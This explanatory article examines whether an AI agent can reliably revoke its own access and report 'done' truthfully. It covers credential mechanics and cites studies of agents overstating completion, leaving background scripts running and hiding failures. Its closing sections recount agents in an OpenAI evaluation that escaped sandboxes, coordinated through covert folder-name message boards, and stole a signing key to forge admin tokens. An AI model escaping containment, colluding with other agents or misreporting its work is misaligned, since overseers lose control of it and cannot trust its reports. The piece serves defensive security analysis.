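# Can an AI Agent Be Trusted to Revoke Its Own Access and Report It Truthfully?

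## What an agent is asked to do when it removes its own access

An AI agent is an AI model that acts on computer systems through tools, over many steps, with little or no human direction. While a chatbot answers a question with text, an agent can open a terminal, run a command, read the result and choose its next command, and it can continue for weeks. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six government agencies from five countries list the usual parts of an agent as a language model, external tools, data sources, a memory and some way of planning. Some agents also start other agents, called sub-agents, to do part of a job. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for what it does.

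When an agent's job ends, somebody has to revoke its access, and often the easiest way is to tell the agent to do it. This was mostly housekeeping until the summer of 2026, when several AI companies disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems (TechTarget, *When AI agents go rogue*, 2026). That summer, OpenAI also listed the revocation of its agents' credentials and the agents' return to the internet under the same date, 8 July.

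A credential is anything that a system accepts as proof of the right to enter, such as a password, a key, a certificate, or a token (a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password). The *credential* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, includes the definition "evidence attesting to one's right to credit or authority". A credential can be copied, and a copy works as well as the original. The system that creates a credential and decides whether it is still valid is the issuer. To revoke a credential, the issuer makes it invalid for everyone who holds a copy. An agent therefore can't revoke a key by deleting its own copy, and has to get the issuer to revoke it.

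People who clean up after computer break-ins use "persistence" to mean anything left on a system that keeps or restores access later, such as an extra account or a scheduled job. They use "remediation" to mean removing unwanted access and its causes. Residual access is any way in that still works after remediation is supposedly finished.

An agent doing ordinary work can leave behind the kind of persistence that an intruder plants on purpose. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which twenty researchers were invited to spend two weeks trying to break several agents that had their own virtual machines, email accounts, memory files and the means to schedule jobs. One researcher asked an agent named Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to make sure the file did not go stale. Ash started two background scripts with no condition for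 stopping and announced "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash said, among other things, that the scripts would be hard to kill later, but it left both running. Another agent in the study set up a scheduled job to look for new messages indefinitely. The researcher was trying to provoke endless loops, so these cases are weak evidence of how often such leftovers occur, but any colleague might make the same kind of request.

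### One key, three weeks later

In an invented but ordinary case, an agent maintains build servers, the machines on which a software company compiles and tests its code. On the first day, the operator gives it one cloud key. Some days later, the agent creates a second key so that two long jobs can run at the same time. It adds a scheduled job that deletes old build files every night. It obtains an authorisation at a partner's service because the builds need a library the partner hosts. It also keeps a notes file so that a new session can pick up the work, and at some point it copies a token into that file.

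When the project closes after three weeks, the operator tells the agent to remove all its access and to say when it has finished. A few minutes later, the agent replies "done".

None of the agent's steps was sinister, and a human engineer in a hurry might have taken the same ones. But the operator handed over one credential, and there are now five things to remove. The records the operator made list only the original credential.

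### Why ask the agent at all

The agent is the obvious one to ask because it created what has to be removed. Its session may still hold the commands that created the second key and the scheduled job, and its notes may mention the partner's service. An engineer starting from nothing would have to reconstruct three weeks of work across at least three systems.

The agent is also fast. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that such systems' processes can outpace human monitoring. This speed is a concern while the agent is setting things up, but it helps when the operator wants them taken down quickly.

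There may also be no list except the agent's own. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published three surveys on the subject in 2026. A company that sells in this market paid for each one, so the figures may overstate the problem. *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reported that only 21% of organisations had a real-time registry of their agents; another 32% relied on records that lag behind events, 8% had no registry and 9% were unsure. In *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), a third of organisations did not know how often their agents' credentials were replaced, and 79% believed that agents open new access paths that are hard to monitor. In April the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 82% had agents running that they had not known about, and 21% had a formal process for retiring one.

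Even these numbers probably make operators look better informed than they are, because a registry of agents is less detailed than a list of what each agent has made. A company could know all its agents by name and not know that one of them holds a second key.

The six agencies recommend that operators keep a trusted registry of agents, compare it periodically with the agents actually running, and refuse any key that is missing from it. They also recommend prohibiting agents from modifying their own privileges. An operator who had followed this advice would have caught the second key early, or the agent could not have created it. Read strictly, the prohibition would also stop an agent from removing its own privileges, and the guidance makes no exception for that. The operator in the example skipped these precautions, which is more common, and now wants to clean up.

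The agent needs access to remove its own access, so it has to keep one working key until the end. After revoking that key, it can still present it and see the cloud provider refuse it, but it can no longer check what else is in the account.

### Two claims in one word

An agent that reports "done" makes two claims that need different kinds of evidence. The first, correctness, is that everything it lists as removed was removed. The second, completeness, is that the list includes everything that should be on it.

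Let *A* be the set of everything that gives the agent access or would restore it, *L* the set of things the agent reports as removed, and *R* the set of things that are gone. The report is correct if every member of *L* is in *R*, and complete if every member of *A* is in *L*. The operator wants no residual access to remain. Neither property guarantees this alone, but together they do, because every member of *A* is then in *R*.

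In the example, *A* has five members: the original key, the second key, the scheduled job, the partner's authorisation and the token in the notes. Suppose the agent lists the first four and has removed all four. The report is correct and every check the operator makes against the list passes, but the token still gives the same access as before.

A bare "done" does not include the list *L*, so the operator has to ask for it before there is anything definite to test. Checking that the list is correct is then manageable. The operator can check whether the cloud provider still shows the second key as valid, whether the job is still in the server's schedule, and whether the partner's service still names the agent among its authorised applications. Each question has a yes-or-no answer that someone who has never seen the agent's work can find. Such checks do catch errors. *Babysitting AI Agents*,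 a 2026 study of failures that users described, paraphrases one user who found that one file out of 15 had never been updated, although the agent had reported otherwise.

The same study separates reports that misdescribe what the agent did (679 cases) from reports that misdescribe the state of the environment (213 cases). "I deleted the key" describes an action, but the operator cares about the state, which is whether the key still works. In one case that Shapira and colleagues describe, a researcher had emailed Ash a secret, a fictional password, and then pressed the agent to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After some back and forth, and with the researcher's approval, it wiped its local email set-up and claimed that the secret was gone. The agent's owner then opened the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there. An agent that deletes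 its copy of a key and reports the key as removed would be making much the same mistake, because the key may still work.

Completeness is harder to establish than correctness because it depends on whether the list leaves anything out. A single overlooked token refutes a claim of completeness, and no number of successful checks on the listed items can prove it. A correct list is weak evidence of completeness at best, since the easiest way to make a list correct is to keep it short. If an agent reports deleting one key and did delete it, the report is correct even if other keys remain active.

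The operator can check a narrower claim, such as whether any valid keys remain in one cloud account. The provider can list them, and if the list is complete, that question is settled. But somebody has to know where to search. Nothing in the cloud account would lead the operator to the partner's service, and the notes file wouldn't show up at that service either. Ash had a similar problem in another case. A researcher demanded that it delete their name from its memory. Ash removed all the researchers' names from its memory files and said the record was gone, but the conversation in the current session still contained everything. A second researcher noticed when Ash acknowledged elsewhere that it knew the first.

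Good records alone are not enough to establish what an agent did. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an agent's signed log passes verification, but a separate mail gateway shows an email that is missing from the log. The agent may have sent it by another route, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The signature authenticates only the entries in the log, so checking it cannot detect an entry that was never written.

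Agents seem to go wrong most often in claims of this second kind. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) sorts 339 claims that agents admitted were false or unsupported after users challenged them into eleven types. The largest type, with 110 claims, was "overstated completeness", in which the agent declared something completely finished when a required part was missing, or a problem entirely removed when an instance remained. The sample covers only programming tasks and errors that a user noticed, so the proportion may not carry over to removing access, but an agent that reports all its access removed when some remains is making the same error.

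### Four ways for "done" to be false

The first is that the agent mistakes a failed action for a success. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". The push succeeded, but it went to a branch in the main repository, while the requested change was in a contributor's copy. The build-server agent could as easily clear the schedule on the wrong machine and receive a genuine success message.

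An agent may also claim something it never checked. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review collections of files, with no pressure to deceive anyone. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread, and in 52.8% of those runs it still claimed to have reviewed them all.

Third, the agent may have forgotten the missing item or never known about it. When a job spans several sessions, the agent that resumes it depends on notes from earlier sessions. If those notes omit the second key, the agent in week three has no reason to look for it. A sub-agent may have created a credential without reporting it, or an installer may have stored a login on the server without any agent requesting it.

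Finally, there is deliberate concealment, in which the agent gives a false account despite having the relevant information. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn of agents that misrepresent their actions to avoid shutdown or constraint. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) disabled the tools an agent needed to read or download a file, to test whether it would admit the failure. According to Smyth and colleagues' summary, agents hid the obstacle and reported success.

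Concealment is hard to establish from the outcome alone. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), researchers planted files that a program would load in place of the software library it needed. The planted code ran in 62 trials. The agent mentioned a risk at some point in 46 of them, but it raised the issue in only 13 final reports, and in three of those it denied that the code had run. Independent file-system logs showed that the code had run 2, 6 and 19 times in those three trials. The logs prove the denials false, but they don't show whether the agent hid the fact, had lost track of it or had never looked.

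## What ends access and what leaves it open

An operator who wants to end an agent's access can stop the agent, tell it to delete its copy of a credential, have the issuer revoke the credential, or wait for it to expire. "We removed its access" could describe any of these, but only revocation and expiry stop the credential from working.

Stopping an agent means its model produces no more output, so it can't choose another command. *Control Room* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a central switch that tracks the jobs running models across the company's research systems and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *OpenAI Deploys AI "Control Room"* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng, reports that a monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room, and the software that runs the model then refuses the job's next request for output. The delay of up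 to 35 seconds comes from a cache in the permission check. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all such requests by default.

If the operator stopped the build-server agent in this way, both cloud keys would still give access to the account, and the nightly job would still run because a scheduled script doesn't need the model. A halt is probably the right first step in an emergency because it stops the agent from creating anything new, but it doesn't revoke any existing credentials.

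Deleting the agent's copy of a key doesn't change that either, though it leaves one copy fewer for somebody to find later.

A credential can expire without anyone revoking it, because the issuer sets an end time when creating it and services refuse it after that time. But many credentials have no end time. An ordinary access key at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, works until somebody disables or deletes it, as the AWS engineer Will Kruse explains in *What to Do If You Inadvertently Expose an AWS Access Key*.

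### From one key to many tokens

Revoking the key that the operator handed over would be enough if the agent had only ever used that key. Often it has used the key to obtain other credentials. At AWS the exchange goes like this:

1. The agent's program asks AWS for a temporary credential and uses the long-lived key to prove that it may have one.
2. AWS checks the key and creates the temporary credential, which consists of a new key and a session token with an end time.
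3. The program presents the temporary credential to the storage or computing service it wants to use. The long-lived key plays no further part.

These temporary credentials last from 15 minutes to 36 hours, with a default of 12 hours, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. A program can also get temporary credentials by taking on a role, a named set of permissions that several people or programs can share. AWS gives these role credentials a default duration of one hour and a maximum of 12.

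An agent that works for three weeks may go through hundreds of these tokens, and the operator will have trouble counting them. Netskope, in *Securing AWS Temporary Tokens*, points out that AWS offers no way to list or directly delete them. The log entry for a token's use doesn't show which account created the token, so the operator has to find that in a separate entry logged when the token was created.

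Deleting the parent key leaves its tokens working. Google Cloud states in the reference page for its key deletion command that short-lived credentials created from the key stay valid. Kruse says the same of replacing an exposed AWS key, although deleting the whole user account does make that user's temporary credentials fail. An AWS customer reported a similar problem in the company's community forum, in *Temp credentials still valid despite deleted the S3 access grant*. After the customer deleted the permission that let a program obtain storage credentials, the credentials the program already had kept working.

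This happens because of how services check tokens. Some tokens are only reference numbers, so a service must contact the issuer to find out what they permit. Others are self-contained. The issuer writes a statement of who the holder is, what the holder may do and when the permission ends, and signs it with a private signing key. Any service with the matching public key can verify the signature without contacting the issuer, which is fast and works even when the issuer is offline. But deleting the parent key changes a record at the issuer, and a service that checks only the signature and the end time never checks that record.

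An issuer can still invalidate a self-contained token by replacing the signing key, but this also invalidates every other token signed with that key, including those of people unconnected to the agent.

AWS's temporary credentials fall somewhere in between, which is why two pages of its documentation appear to contradict each other. *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that they "cannot be revoked" before they expire, while the page on disabling permissions explains how to revoke them. The credentials do stay valid until they expire, but AWS checks the holder's permissions at every request, so an administrator can make them useless by adding a rule that denies everything. The denial has to be explicit, because if a storage bucket has its own rule admitting the account, removing the account's permissions leaves the bucket open.

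### Giving up a token through OAuth

The partner's service in the build-server example would probably use OAuth, a standard that lets an account owner give a program access to the account without sharing the password. The program typically receives an access token, which it sends with each request, and a refresh token, which it exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes how a program gives up these tokens. The program sends the token to a dedicated address at the issuer and identifies itself. The issuer checks that the token belongs to that program, invalidates it, and replies with code 200, the usual web code for success. Depending on its policy, the issuer may also invalidate related tokens and the underlying authorisation.

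An agent can correctly follow the standard procedure for revoking its own access and still leave access open. The standard requires issuers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. If an issuer doesn't support revoking access tokens, an agent that revokes its refresh token still has a working access token until that token expires. Revoking only the access token is worse, because the issuer may leave the refresh token valid, and the agent's software can use it to get another access token immediately.

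The reply also doesn't prove that the agent revoked the right token. An issuer sends code 200 both when it has revoked the token and when the token was invalid to begin with. Lodderstedt and colleagues reason that an invalid token is already in the desired state. An agent that submits a mistyped or truncated token therefore gets the same reply as if it had submitted the right one, and it could report success in good faith when the real token has not been revoked.

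An account owner who knows that an authorisation exists can withdraw it at the issuer without having the token, so the operator doesn't depend on the agent to revoke it.

### Informing the services

Revoking an OAuth token notifies the issuer, but not services that check self-contained tokens themselves. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* describes a system that closes part of this gap. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) dates the system's general release to January 2022.

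Services such as Microsoft's email and file storage subscribe to certain events at Entra, the company's identity system. When an administrator disables an account, resets its password or revokes its sessions, Entra sends the event to the subscribed services. The next time a program presents a token from that account, the service checks the token against the events it has received and refuses it, even if the token has hours left before it expires. The program then has to request a new token from Entra, which rechecks every condition before issuing one.

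Microsoft aims to respond in near real time but allows for delays of up to 15 minutes. Removing an account from a group or changing an access policy can take up to a day to have effect unless the administrator also revokes the sessions. Guest accounts aren't covered. Because Microsoft now relies mainly on events to end access, it lets tokens in these sessions last up to 28 hours instead of the default one hour. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) questions whether the longer lifetimes are a good thing. The doubt seems fair, since a token could keep working for up to 28 hours if an event doesn't arrive.

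Agents often run under software accounts that don't belong to any person, and these accounts have weaker protection. According to Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026), a disabled or deleted software account can now lose access to Graph, Microsoft's main programming interface, within minutes. This applies only to supported accounts whose software requests the feature, and licensing limits apply. Azure DevOps, where companies build and test code, is closer to the running example. Without the feature, it can take up to an hour to react to a deleted account, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* page.

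### How long a revocation takes to spread

Large issuers keep copies of their records on many servers around the world. A revocation reaches these servers one after another, so some keep accepting the credential after it has been revoked. The propagation delay is the time from the revocation until the last server rejects the credential.

AWS says that a policy change might take a few minutes to take effect. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* gives a typical time of two minutes for a policy change, but seven minutes or longer is possible. Changes to a group typically take several minutes but can take hours, and removing a member is generally slower than adding one.

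Published figures for how long access lasts after revocation don't cover every type of credential. Google had not documented the delay for its API keys, which Leon (2026), of the security company Aikido, measured in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*. In each of ten trials, he created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests per second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The deleted keys kept working for a median of around 16 minutes, with a range from nearly 8 to nearly 23. During that time, Google's console no longer showed the key, and Google had stated in the deletion dialog that nobody could use it any more. Google at first declined to fix this, then reopened the report on 22 May 2026 as a top-priority bug, so the delay may be shorter now.

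| Change | Delay until access ends | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Google service account key deleted | about 5 seconds (measured) | Leon |
| Newer Gemini API key deleted | about 1 minute (measured) | Leon |
| AWS policy changed | a few minutes | AWS |
| Google Cloud policy changed | typically 2 minutes, possibly 7 or longer | Google Cloud |
| Microsoft account disabled, with continuous evaluation | up to 15 minutes | Microsoft |
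| Google API key deleted | 8 to 23 minutes (measured) | Leon |
| Google Cloud group membership changed | typically several minutes, possibly hours | Google Cloud |
| Microsoft group or access policy changed | up to a day | Microsoft |

Leon's trials also show why one refused request proves little. A minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. In a second experiment, he sent requests from three regions at once, and a median of 22% succeeded from the Asian region over the whole period, compared with about 49% from the American and European ones. At a success rate of 22%, a single test of a key that still works has a 78% chance of being refused. Ten refusals in a row would happen about 8% of the time if the requests were independent. They probably aren't, because requests from one machine tend to reach the same servers, so a run of refusals is even weaker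 evidence that the key is dead. Leon advises allowing 30 minutes for the deletion of such a key to take effect.

### When access actually ends

For one credential, let *e* be the time at which it expires, *r* the time at which the issuer revokes it, and *d* the propagation delay. If the credential has no end time, *e* is infinite. If nobody revokes it, *r* is infinite. The credential stops working at *e* or at *r* + *d*, whichever is earlier. Access as a whole ends when the last credential stops working:

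*T* = max over all credentials of min(*e*, *r* + *d*)

Suppose the agent uses its cloud key at 11:50 to get a token that lasts 12 hours. The operator deletes the key at 12:00, and the deletion takes five minutes to spread. The key has no end time of its own, so it works until 12:05, when the deletion has spread. Nobody revokes the token, so it works until it expires at 23:50. *T* is therefore 23:50, nearly 12 hours after the deletion. An operator who tests the key at 12:10 will see a refusal and may well conclude that the agent's access has ended.

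If the operator also denies the token all permissions at 12:00, with the same five-minute delay, *T* falls to 12:05.

Even 23:50 is correct only if the agent's software obtained no further token between 12:00 and 12:05, while some servers still accepted the key. Leon mentions earlier work by Eduard Agavriloae, who found that a deleted AWS key could create new credentials for about four seconds. In the example, a token issued just before 12:05 would last until just before 00:05 the next day. The usual remedy, revoking the role's sessions, can miss this token because it doesn't affect anyone who takes on the role afterwards, as AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains. The operator should therefore revoke the tokens again once the key's own delay has passed.

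Now suppose a scheduled job survives the clean-up and can request tokens without the deleted key, for example by using the agent's second key. It requests a new 12-hour token every 11 hours. At 22:50 it obtains one that lasts until 10:50 the next morning, and at 09:50 it obtains another that lasts until 21:50. Each token expires on time, but the job always has a newer one, so *T* is infinite. If the operator revoked every existing token, access would stop for at most 11 hours, until the job's next request.

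If anything left can issue or obtain new credentials, access doesn't end until somebody removes that ability. Once that ability is gone everywhere, any remaining access can last no longer than the longest token lifetime.

### One integration, hundreds of organisations

The formula is harder to apply when the credentials come from different issuers, as a large theft in August 2025 showed. Drift is an AI chat agent that the software company Salesloft offers to businesses for sorting sales enquiries. Hundreds of businesses had each given Drift OAuth authorisation to access their records at Salesforce, which hosts customer data. Attackers obtained Drift's tokens. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, puts the number of affected organisations at more than 700. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity software, and argues for products of that kind, so the dates and counts are more reliable than the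 diagnosis.

By this account, the attackers copied data between 8 and 17 August, and Google's threat researchers saw activity until at least 18 August. Drift revoked its credentials on 20 August. Cloudflare, a network company and one of the victims, received notice on 23 August. Each customer had authorised Drift separately, so no single credential opened every account, but one theft exposed all the authorisations. Each organisation checked Drift's tokens on its own and could not see what the same program was doing at the others.

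The data stolen from Cloudflare included 104 Cloudflare API tokens. Cloudflare had issued these itself, so Drift's revocation on 20 August did not affect them. If Cloudflare first heard of the theft three days later, it could not have known to revoke them before then. A clean-up therefore has to consider credentials that an agent read in a support ticket or a configuration file, as well as those it received or created.

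There is a published standard for sending revocations between organisations, and Microsoft's continuous evaluation builds on it, so Kolhe goes a little too far in concluding that organisations have no standard way to receive them. But the standard only helps when both parties have adopted it, and the operator of the build servers can't assume that the partner has.

### What to check for

Google Cloud's informal guidance on compromised AI agents includes searching for unfamiliar accounts, agent identities, sessions and running instances, and reviewing who may generate tokens. Kruse tells AWS customers to check for "persistent or residual access" after exposing a key. The list below combines their advice with the residues from the build-server example.

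| Residue | What the operator should establish |
|---|---|
| Second keys | Which keys exist for every account the agent could use, including disabled ones |
| Extra accounts | Which users, software accounts and group memberships have appeared since the agent started |
| Live sessions | Which tokens the agent obtained, and when the last one expires |
| Delegated authorisations | Whether the agent still appears among the authorised applications at each outside service |
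| Scheduled jobs and background processes | What runs without the agent, and which credential each job uses |
| Signing keys | Who holds a private key whose signatures any service still trusts |
| Rights to create credentials | Who can request tokens for another account, create keys or re-enable them |
| Copies | Which credentials appear in notes, memory files, transcripts, code and backups |

Disabled keys are on the list because disabling is reversible. Google Cloud's *Disable and enable service account keys* recommends disabling a key first and deleting it once it's clear that nobody needs it, and Kruse gives similar advice for AWS. This is a sensible way to avoid breaking something by accident, but anyone with the right permission can re-enable the key at any time. Google's console also has a button for restoring deleted API keys.

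Signing keys deserve close attention even when there are few of them. A person or program that holds one can create new self-contained tokens without asking the issuer, so there may be no record of their creation. Leftover signing material is a real risk, as OpenAI found in July 2026.

The order of work follows from the formula. The operator should first revoke or disable whatever can create or restore access: signing keys, creation rights, scheduled jobs, accounts and long-lived keys. After the propagation delay, the operator should revoke the tokens that came from them. Revoking tokens first is mostly wasted effort, because a surviving job can replace them within seconds.

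Deleting copies of a token can come last, because a copy in the agent's notes file is harmless once the issuer has revoked the token. Searching the notes is still worthwhile, mainly to find credentials that nobody had listed. Proving that every copy is gone is much harder, and revocation usually makes it unnecessary.

### Does knowledge in the model count?

An agent that reads a password during a job normally holds it in the text of the current session or in a memory file. Its model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, don't change while it works. But if somebody later trains a model on transcripts of the job, the password could end up in that model's weights, and every copy of the model might then be able to reproduce it.

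A model that can reproduce a password from its training has a usable credential until the issuer revokes it, just as if the password were stored in a file. Reliably searching a model's weights for a particular secret is not practical, so the operator should revoke any credential that may have gone into training, even if the model never repeats it.

The agent may also have learned the names of the servers or the layout of the network. These facts aren't credentials, because no system accepts them as proof of the right to enter, though they would help somebody who already had a way in. But an agent that knows of an unrepaired security flaw may be able to return without any credential, so the flaw counts as residual access. The operator has to repair the flaw, because revocation can't close it, and making the model forget it would still leave it for anyone else to find.

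### Who should end the access, and at what cost

In theory, self-revocation takes the least work, because the agent already has the tokens and OAuth has a standard procedure for revoking them. But the agent can only revoke access it has a record of, and giving it the power to revoke may be dangerous. In AWS, revoking a role's sessions requires permission to write the role's policies. An agent with that permission could generally give the role more access as easily as it could take access away.

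An operator can revoke credentials at the issuer without giving the agent the power to revoke them or relying on its cooperation. However, someone has to know that each credential exists and which issuer it came from. Less selective tools also disrupt other users. AWS's session revocation, for example, applies to everyone using the role. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that revocation also creates work for the issuer, which must keep records of tokens and exchange messages with the services that accept them.

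Short-lived credentials avoid the need for a complete list of tokens. If every token lasts an hour, a forgotten one expires within the hour. With one-hour tokens in the earlier example, the token from 11:50 would expire at 12:50, and even one issued at the end of the propagation delay would expire by 13:05. With AWS's minimum lifetime of 15 minutes, the last token would expire by 12:20.

The drawback of short-lived tokens is constant renewal. A three-week job needs about 500 one-hour tokens or about 2,000 fifteen-minute ones, and the work can fail at every renewal. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes before it built continuous evaluation and found that they made its services less reliable without removing the risk. Something must also have the right to renew the tokens. If the agent holds that right as a permanent key, it still has a long-lived credential, which is the problem short-lived tokens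 were meant to solve.

For an agent like the one on the build servers, it is probably better for the operator to run the renewal system and give the agent only one-hour tokens that can't be used to create others. When the project ends, the operator switches off renewal, and if the agent also revokes its own token, access only ends up to an hour sooner. The operator has to build and guard the renewal system, and the agent's work stops whenever that system fails. If the partner's service issues refresh tokens with no end date, somebody would still have to withdraw that authorisation there.

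## How access survived the clean-up at OpenAI in July 2026

OpenAI cleaned up after its own agents twice in July 2026 and missed something both times. People, not the agents, did this work, and they had full rights over the systems and every reason to finish the job. The case shows that a complete clean-up is hard even for an honest party that can look anywhere.

The agents were taking a security test when they broke out of their isolated environment and into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This section concerns what they left behind at OpenAI. Most of what is public about that comes from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, whose key findings the security company CrowdStrike helped to validate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' behaviour for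 the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, mostly between 7 and 13 July. Their study did not cover the later break-in at OpenAI, the origins of the behaviour in training or the remediation, and they did not check OpenAI's report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report is almost all text, whereas Hugging Face's account includes code and evidence from its systems. Outsiders assessing the clean-up therefore rely on a self-report, much as an operator does when an agent reports "done", though OpenAI's is long and often self-critical.

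### The first clean-up, 5 to 7 July

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. But the sandboxes could reach a shared service that OpenAI ran so agents could install software packages. The service was a copy of JFrog's Artifactory, and many sandboxes used the same credential for it. From May, agents in training runs left notes for one another on this service. On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights by exploiting a flaw in how the service renewed tokens. They created a permanent account and installed add-ons that let them run commands on the service.

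On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the service and it went down. The next day, responders found the unauthorised account, the add-ons, changed settings and several unapproved repositories (storage areas for packages). They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Early on 6 July, they brought a rebuilt copy online. OpenAI stopped giving new jobs the shared credential, blocked the flawed token route and restricted what agents could request. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

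As far as outsiders can tell, the list of removals was correct, and the rebuild may have made up for a gap in it. OpenAI mentions one unauthorised account in its text but lists two in its table of events, created nine minutes apart. If responders had worked from a list of one, the second account would have survived. Replacing the service with a fresh copy should have removed both.

The rebuild could not remove weaknesses in the software itself. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the service again, this time using a flaw that OpenAI had not known about. Without the old credentials or any other login, they could also create folders in the rebuilt service, and on 9 July they obtained access tokens from it that were valid for a year. An operator would therefore have been wrong to assume that the agents had no credentials, although later attempts to turn this access into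 administrator rights failed.

Revoking known credentials leaves unknown ones in place, and in this case it also left access that required no credential. Someone could have found this remaining access by starting a new sandbox without a credential, trying to reach an outside address, and requesting a token from the service.

The token test would probably have been easy. The internet test is harder, because a refusal shows only that the route tried is closed. OpenAI's table records three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service on 6 July, but doesn't identify who made them. The service refused all three, yet an attempt about 35 hours later succeeded. A useful test would therefore have needed a tester about as persistent as the agents.

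OpenAI already had some of the information that the July responders lacked. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, responders investigated an alert about scanning inside the network and traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of the July response did not know about the board or what the messages between agents meant, and the rebuild erased the old messages only as a side effect. A search of earlier alerts about the same service would have alerted the responders to the board, and they might then have asked whether agents could build another.

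### A new message channel on 8 July

The new agents could still leave notes, by writing them in the names of folders instead of in files as earlier agents had. OpenAI dates the first such folder to 16:01 UTC on 8 July. Wijk and colleagues place the first message on what became the main board at about 23:00. Within three hours of that message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

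The agents can't have learned this from the old board, because the rebuild had erased it. OpenAI points to training instead. Most of the activity came from an internal research prototype that OpenAI had trained while the old board and the unintended internet access existed. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a reward. If an agent completed a task with help from another agent's notes, training would have made its successors more likely to look for such notes. OpenAI later reviewed one of the prototype's training runs and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

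Cleaning up the servers a model used doesn't remove what the model learned in training, because that is stored in the weights, and every agent started from those weights has it. No issuer can revoke a habit of looking for other agents the way it could revoke a credential.

Alternatively, any capable model might have found the channel afresh, since the rebuilt service still let each agent see traces of what others were doing. Wijk and colleagues' account of the agent that started the main board fits this explanation fairly well. The agent first created folders to see whether they would help it cheat on its task, and noticed that other agents used the same service. It used a folder name to ask for help only after seven hours, when it had concluded that the task was impossible. It did not know that other agents had started a smaller board about five hours earlier.

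Both explanations are probably partly right, with training making the agents more inclined to look for other agents and the service allowing them to find some. Testing a model trained before May on the same tasks in the same rebuilt service would help to separate the two effects, but OpenAI's report contains no such comparison. The cause affects the remedy, because an operator can repair the service but may have to withdraw a model that learned the habit in training.

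The agents also still had a reason to cheat. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these are probably impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Yet on 7 July OpenAI restarted the test with the same tasks.

OpenAI could have checked for a leftover of this kind with a trial run, starting a small number of agents in the rebuilt environment and monitoring their reasoning and traffic before it launched tens of thousands. It already had monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning, but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from some hindsight, since OpenAI learned from the investigation what to look for.

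### The signing key, 13 to 19 July

On 13 July, Hugging Face shut the agents out of its systems. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents noticed their keys had stopped working, and one of them told the others that a token was conclusively invalid. Another agent's token for a different service had expired, and the agent considered whether it could make a new one.

At OpenAI, agents had gained that ability the same morning. They had copied the private key that the package service used to sign its tokens, and had created an administrator token with it. The service accepted the token, and OpenAI didn't notice at the time.

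Six days later, agents running on a different internal model found signing-key material, the means to decrypt it, and code for making tokens. Earlier agents had left all this in a part of the service's storage that anyone on the network could read without logging in. The new agents created their own administrator token, and the service accepted that too.

This access probably came from the theft on 13 July, in which case it was not left over from the clean-up of 5 July. No one had tried to remove anything between those dates. But even if responders had removed every account and token the agents had made on 14 July, the stolen key would still have worked, which is why signing keys have to be revoked before tokens. OpenAI also says the agents did not need to keep a program running in the service, because they could create new administrator credentials at will.

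The access also remained after the agents of 13 July had stopped. Another agent can gain residual access that it had no part in creating, even if it runs on a different model.

Responders could have found the key material by searching the service's readable storage for it. They could also have compared the tokens in use with the service's record of issued tokens, if it kept one, since a forged token would have been missing from that record. The simplest option was to replace the signing key, which would have made every stolen copy useless, including any that responders never found.

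The forged token led to wider access on 19 July, when agents became administrators of a cluster of machines in OpenAI's research network. They read 956 secrets from the store where OpenAI kept credentials for its systems, including the package service's master keys and credentials for the sensors of a security monitoring tool. Every credential in that store then needed replacing at its own issuer. An alert about unusual account activity had come at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

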